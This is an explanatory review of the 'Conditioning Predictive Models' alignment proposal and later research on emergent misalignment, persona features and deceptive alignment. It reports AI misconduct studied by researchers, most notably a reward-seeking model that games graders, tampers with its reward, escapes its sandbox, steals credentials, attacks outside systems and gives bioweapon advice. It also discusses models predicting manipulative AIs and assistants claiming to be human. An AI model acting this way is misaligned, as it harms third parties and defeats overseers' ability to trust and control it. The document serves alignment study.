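Suppose a model can give two answers. The better one has a prior probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and the worse one has a prior of 0.9 and a reward of 0. With $b = 0.5$, the better answer's weight is $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$ and the worse answer's is 0.9, so the better answer's probability rises to about 0.45. Weakening the penalty to $b = 0.1$ raises its weight to about 2,203 and its probability to above 0.999. With no penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-reward text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

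Some rewards correspond exactly to a condition. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a person for the probability $p$ that an output has some property and using $\log p$ as the reward. With $b = 1$, the formula multiplies the prior by $p$, which is ordinary conditioning on the property. With $b = 0.5$, it multiplies by $p^2$, as if two independent witnesses had reported the property. But many rewards don't correspond to a clear condition. If people reward beautiful images, the model might predict a more beautiful world, or one where someone is trying to flatter the rater. A reward for helpfulness fits both a helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful.

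Under the formula, the danger of predicting other AIs also returns. Suppose the original model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to an answer of the kind a manipulative AI would write, and raters give that answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. With $b = 0.1$, its probability rises to about 69%. The model would be unsafe even though it is a perfectly conditioned predictor.

The theorem describes a model's outputs at an ideal end point that real training may not reach. For example, fine-tuned models often show mode collapse, meaning they favor one kind of high-reward answer and neglect others that are just as good. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the ideal, but they think it could make a model safer by keeping it from writing things that no human would write. A bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't cover how a model produces its outputs. An agent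 could satisfy the formula by imitating $\pi^*$ throughout training and then behave quite differently afterwards.

### Evidence from narrow fine-tuning

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposed testing for signs of agency, for instance by asking a model what it would do if humans wanted to shut it down, and comparing models with more and less RLHF. It cited initial results from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). The 2022 study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are old and developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then. As the report acknowledged, the test is also flawed because a predictor conditioned to act like an agent will give an agent's answers too.

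More informative evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers got similar results in three model families by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. A very small addition to a model's weights was enough to produce the effect. The effect also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, because the altered model may still refuse openly harmful requests.

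*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by treating the training examples as evidence about the assistant's character. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples make a malicious character more probable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model assigns a 5% probability to the assistant being malicious, a 50% probability to a malicious assistant writing such code, and a 1% probability to an honest one doing so. A single example then raises the probability that the assistant is malicious from 5% to about 72%.

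If the user asks for insecure code, however, an honest assistant would also write it, so the example is almost no evidence about the assistant's character. When researchers trained on the same code but changed the prompts to request it, the broad misalignment disappeared. This is good evidence for something like conditioning, because a model that merely picked up bad habits from the code should have done so either way. The model might instead have learned a simple rule about doing what the prompt asks, so the evidence isn't decisive.

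Several groups have examined the models' internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features. They trained the autoencoder on the model as it was before any fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly pushed the model towards misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. In real chats, it responded to prompts that try to give the assistant a different character.

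Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them back to nearly normal. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

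So fine-tuning seems to draw on characters that the model learned from its training text, as one would expect of a conditioned predictor. But the stripped-down agent that Hubinger and colleagues worry about would also be built from machinery for predicting characters. These experiments don't show whether a feature for villains is active because the model is predicting a villain or because the villain's way of choosing actions now controls the model.

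Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well it would score on particular alignment questions afterwards, which suggests that the starting point matters. But they also tried several training schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned overall. If the order of learning mattered a great deal, some schedule might have done better, though the search was small. They also describe the misalignment as uneven across questions, which fits a mixture of predicted characters somewhat better than an agent with one stable goal.

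### Assistants as characters

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend this explanation to ordinary assistants. In their persona selection model, an AI learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit several earlier writers with the idea, including Hubinger and his co-authors.

Some of their evidence comes from behaviour that nobody seems to have trained for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans like sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, it went on to name the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. A model that fills in the character of an AI from its training text would write this. It is much harder to see how training could have given Claude an actual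 desire for paperclips.

Marks and colleagues still find the strict view that fine-tuning is just conditioning "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". In one of their tests, a user announces that a coin toss will decide whether the assistant answers a simple question about dice (heads) or writes a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply (tails). The text stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the *user's* message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the more agreeable task held across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped which side of the coin led to which task. The original pre-trained model gave each side about 50%.

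The outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on what Claude would like to do, so fine-tuning had changed more than the model's picture of the Assistant. This could mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, that it now predicts stories in which things go well for the Assistant, or that the Assistant's traits now affect everything it writes. A predictor conditioned on whole conversations that people would rate highly might well favour heads too. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the simplest version of the RLHF conditioning hypothesis than against the hypothesis as a whole.

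Other evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a data file, much as a pre-trained model might. However, researchers have found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, appear only after fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues also describe a possible middle case. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. Neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would be deceiving its users.

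### A model that seeks reward

The hardest case for the hypothesis to explain comes from Anthropic researchers, including Hubinger. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack.

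The models trained on insecure code became hostile across many subjects, but Hacker-Opus appeared aligned whenever there was no clear grader or misbehaving would earn no reward. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire for a high score. This looks a lot like the score-seeking agents on the authors' original list. It doesn't look like deceptive alignment in their sense, because Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task.

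One could still describe Hacker-Opus as a predictor fixed on the character of an AI that will do anything to pass a test. The formula from Korbak and colleagues allows for this, since a large enough reward relative to the penalty can make a very unlikely character dominate. But the hypothesis is useful only if a user can steer the model by changing what it is told, and Hacker-Opus was difficult to steer. In one simulation, its instructions prohibited attacks on anything outside the test, but it attacked an outside system that it had described as real. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons. A predictor might be expected to follow that example, but Hacker-Opus attacked anyway.

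## Whether the plan can compete, and why few took it up

A safe way to use AI won't prevent much harm if a more dangerous way is cheaper or works better, since some developers will choose the dangerous way. Hubinger and colleagues ask how hard their predictor would be to build and how much it could do compared with other AI systems. In 2023 they expected that building it would cost little, and they were more worried about whether it could do as much as other systems.

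### The cost of building a predictor

The leading language models of the time already seemed to be predictors. Developers used the vast majority of their computing power on pre-training, and Woolverton and her co-authors guessed that fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities a model already had. On that view, a developer who wants a predictor can use the same kind of model and choose its conditions more carefully. This would still take some extra effort, because it is harder to build a model that never predicts AIs than one that sometimes does. But it may be easier to fine-tune a model to "predict a human researcher" than to "be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant".

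There was little evidence that such models could forecast real events. Hubinger and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-2-style models did decidedly worse than the pooled forecasts of human experts. They treat it only as a sign that the approach is possible.

They also admit that the cost argument fails if the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is false, since developers would then have to stop using RLHF or change it substantially.

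This exception matters more now that reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training. Hacker-Opus doesn't show what ordinary training produces, since its makers deliberately chose tasks it could cheat on. But a developer can no longer assume that a model is still a predictor after heavy reinforcement learning, and one who gives up such training to be safe may fall behind competitors who keep using it.

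### The max human level

The largest limit on performance comes from predicting only humans. Woolverton and her co-authors hope to reach what they call the "max human" level, where a model can do any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Asking for more than that practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI, so the method can't align arbitrarily powerful models. They hope that the first models able to change the world drastically will still be below this limit, and that people can use them to work out how to align the next ones.

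An AI result that no human had achieved could still fall within this limit, since a strong enough team with five good years might have found it too. But the method can fail well below the limit, because a model's predictions depend on who probably did the work, as with the chess game. Suppose a model assigns a 2% chance to humans proving some theorem by a given date and a 40% chance to an AI proving it. Given a proof with that date, its estimates make an AI author 20 times as likely as a human one, even though humans could have written it. This seems a more immediate problem for the plan than tasks beyond all human ability.

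### Asking only for what the model can do

Hubinger and colleagues advise users to stay on the "capability elicitation frontier", which means asking for results as good as the model can produce but no better. Asking for more adds risk, and the user gains nothing if the model can't deliver. They therefore advise against asking for a full solution to alignment until a model can produce one, although the request might well bring out a weaker model's best work.

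One way to control the level is to use a decision transformer, which predicts an output's reward before producing the output. A user can then ask for a particular reward instead of a high one. This could also make mistakes worse, because a careless user could ask for a reward far above anything in the training data.

Users would have to recognise when the answers had stopped improving. That is feasible for computer programs they can test, but much harder for alignment research, where experts disagree about what counts as progress. The model might also predict what a manipulative AI would write, which could look like a great improvement. The advice therefore works best where people can check the answers, which is also where they least need the method.

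### Reasoning and speaking like a human

Step-by-step reasoning lets language models solve harder problems. If a model is a predictor, the written steps are evidence that the text's author reasons well, and they split one hard prediction into several easier ones. Hubinger and colleagues expect any competitive use of predictors to need such reasoning, which would have to be human reasoning to be safe.

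Humans and AIs are good at different things, so a person may break a problem into parts that suit people but not the model. A user could ask for a human with the model's own strengths and weaknesses, but such a person would seem more likely to be an AI. The user could also have the predicted human plan the work for an AI, but this gives the model evidence that the world it is predicting contains AIs. Woolverton and her co-authors call the mismatch "overall a serious problem".

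Reinforcement learning has probably made it harder for the plan to compete. Training that rewards correct final answers favours whatever written steps lead to them, whether or not a person would reason that way. A developer who insists on human reasoning therefore gives up the reasoning adapted to the model that competitors get from this training.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" treats two other advantages that an agent might have over a predictor as less worrying. An agent might manage its own attention better, but a good predictor also has to concentrate on the parts of the world that matter. A predictor may also waste effort on details such as synonyms and formatting, but the report argues that a prompt that makes the style clear would remove much of that burden.

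A model that predicts a helpful human will say that it is human if someone asks, which is accurate as a prediction but false as a statement about the system. "Conditioning Predictive Models" points out that the European Union's proposed AI Act would restrict such impersonation. It suggests predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers as if an AI had given them. Either arrangement might be strange enough to make the model predict a real AI instead. If the model is an agent rather than a predictor, training it to call itself human would teach it to lie.

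Contrary to the original advice to avoid predicting AIs, developers train their assistants to say that they are AIs. That identity is now part of the product, so following the advice would require developers to change the assistants themselves, not just the prompts.

### Acting before careless users

Hubinger and colleagues want developers to start using predictive models for safety research while they are still weak. An early model might imitate a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Even if it could never do better than that person's best days, a long run of such days would be valuable. Weaker models would also come longer before any malign superintelligence, which makes their predictions safer. And people would learn to condition models before mistakes became catastrophic.

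The same models might also predict that a planned AI system would ruin the world. People could probably trust that prediction, but not one that everything would look fine, since a hostile system might fake the evidence. Predictions a few days ahead might also help people find arguments that persuade laboratories to slow down. "Conditioning Predictive Models" warns that this could backfire if the arguments were convincing but false. Strange actions based on predictions would also leave traces, which a later model might treat as signs of a manipulative AI. This would leave less room for unusual conditions in future predictions.

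Other developers would be a problem even if the leading one were careful. They would probably copy a type of model that had already succeeded, but they would have less reason to copy its safe prompts, because trying a different prompt takes almost no money or effort. Even in the leading laboratory, a curious employee might ask the model about future share prices or great-grandchildren and read a prediction of what a malign AI would write. Others might ask for weapon designs from a world in which a global war had prevented advanced AI.

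The leading developer would therefore have to greatly reduce the danger from AI before others used similar models carelessly, while preventing careless use by its own staff. Woolverton and her co-authors consider this one of the largest difficulties with their approach. The approach is also hard to reconcile with ordinary commercial practice, in which companies sell access to powerful models and customers write most of the prompts.

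### Three risks that trade against each other

The deployment plan draws on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, which james.lucassen posted in 2022 under Hubinger's mentorship. "Conditioning Predictive Models" takes three categories of risk from it. *Timeout risk* is the risk that careful developers do too little and someone else causes a catastrophe. *Simulation risk* is the risk that they ask for too much and the model predicts a manipulative superintelligence. *Downside risk* is the risk that their own actions could cause a catastrophe in some other way, for example because the supposed predictor is a deceptive agent or because the predicted humans give dangerous advice.

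Asking for many years of research reduces timeout risk, and asking for a plan that respected researchers have checked reduces downside risk, but both raise simulation risk. Removing text about dangerous AI from the training data lowers simulation risk but may leave the model too weak to help in time.

Lucassen and colleagues recommend moving risk from the larger dangers to the smaller ones. If the three risks are independent, at 50% for timeout, 1% for simulation and 20% for other downsides, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 40%. Moving ten percentage points from timeout to simulation raises it to about 43%, because useful predictions more often arrive before time runs out. If simulation risk were already 50%, the same move would reduce the chance of success. In 2022 nobody was using predictors this way, so simulation risk was close to zero, which left plenty of room for such trades.

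They also compare conditioning on a success with trying to achieve it in reality. With $m$ again for the hidden superintelligence and $q$ for the chance of success without one, the chance that the prediction has a human source is

$$\frac{(1-m)\,q}{m+(1-m)\,q}$$

This is greater than $q$ whenever

$$q < \frac{1-2m}{1-m}$$

For a plan with a 10% chance of success, conditioning gives about a 47% chance of a human source if $m$ is 0.1, but only 13% if $m$ is 0.4. If $m$ is 0.5, it gives 9%, which is worse than trying the plan, and conditioning doesn't help any plan once $m$ is 0.5 or higher.

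The formula also shows when to divide up a task. Suppose that $m$ is 0.01 and a plan has two independent steps, each with a 1% chance of success. Asking for both at once gives about a 1% chance of a human source. Asking for each step separately gives about a 50% chance each time, or about a 25% chance that both answers have a human source. But for plans that are more likely to work, Lucassen and colleagues find that a single prediction can be better, because each separate prediction adds another chance that the source is a malign AI.

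The comparison favors conditioning by assuming that a solution from predicted humans always works, but disadvantages it by assuming that a hidden AI can always fake exactly what the user asks to see. The formula also leaves out an advantage of conditioning. The predicted humans only have to write a solution down, which they can do even in a world where a nuclear war has left them unable to use it. But conditioning has a corresponding limitation, because a user can copy research out of a predicted world but not a treaty or a community of trained researchers.

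### The response

Hudson (2024), in *The Case for Predictive Models*, reported that the work had drawn mostly positive reactions but little discussion. Most of the authors had moved on to other subjects, and one researcher was surprised to hear that Hudson was still working on predictive models. Hudson suspected that the report's length had worked against it, since it had to introduce predictive models and then argue for a particular way of using them.

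Hudson was still optimistic. He argued that any agent that chooses actions by their consequences must contain a predictor, which developers might be able to extract. A few additions can also turn a strong predictor into an agent, so he thought the largest risk was that a laboratory with a powerful predictor would do this instead of using it for safety. He also separated the wider subject from the original plan. A person could propose a policy, ask a predictor what would happen and judge the result, without asking about an imagined world.

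In the comments on *The Case for Predictive Models*, one reader called the safety proposal "extremely dubious" and argued that it could beat ordinary fine-tuning only if models behaved very much like ideal predictors and users knew exactly which condition a prompt had set. A user who tried prompts until the answers improved would be optimising for good-looking answers, much as reinforcement learning does, and would lose the supposed advantage. The commenter also thought that models would need to know they were AIs, and that a model asked to imitate a human might notice that it was an AI and perform far worse.

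The most serious objection was that careful conditioning might need a larger model to give the same help. Suppose GPT-6, then an imagined future model, could make safety research ten times faster if developers used every available method to bring out its abilities. If careful conditioning brought out less, the world might have to wait for GPT-8 to get the same speedup. GPT-8 would be much smarter and therefore more dangerous, and everyone would have to agree not to use GPT-6 fully in the meantime.

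Hudson mostly agreed about the models of the time, but replied that larger models would come anyway and bring problems such as faked observations and predictions that change their own outcome. Deceptive alignment would also become more likely, making ordinary fine-tuning riskier. This is a good reason to study the dangers of powerful predictors, but it doesn't show that anyone should use the conditioning plan when a smaller model could do the same work.

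"Conditioning Predictive Models" partly answers the objection by proposing that people use the best available model at every stage instead of waiting for a much larger one. That avoids the delay but not the loss of performance, so the strength of the objection depends on how much more work a given model can do when fine-tuned than when carefully conditioned. The report lists as an open problem whether developers could train models to predict humans without making them less capable.

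Another commenter still considered the work "very relevant" and warned that a pure predictor might predict a deceptively aligned AI. Even the sceptic thought it reasonable to adjust training on the hypothesis that models behave somewhat like conditioned predictors after reinforcement learning. The commenters disagreed mainly about the plan, not about whether the hypothesis was worth investigating.

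Hubinger later discussed the report again in a forum exchange about *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023 that appeared about a year later. He said that since about mid-2022 he had thought pre-training, even with light further training, was unlikely to produce a coherent deceptive agent. He first put the chance at about 1%, then corrected it to 5%. His critic doubted that the simplicity of prediction mattered much, and asked why "the data was collected in this way" should be simpler than "the answers were rated in this way". The critic found the report's other two arguments, about self-knowledge and planning ahead, more persuasive.
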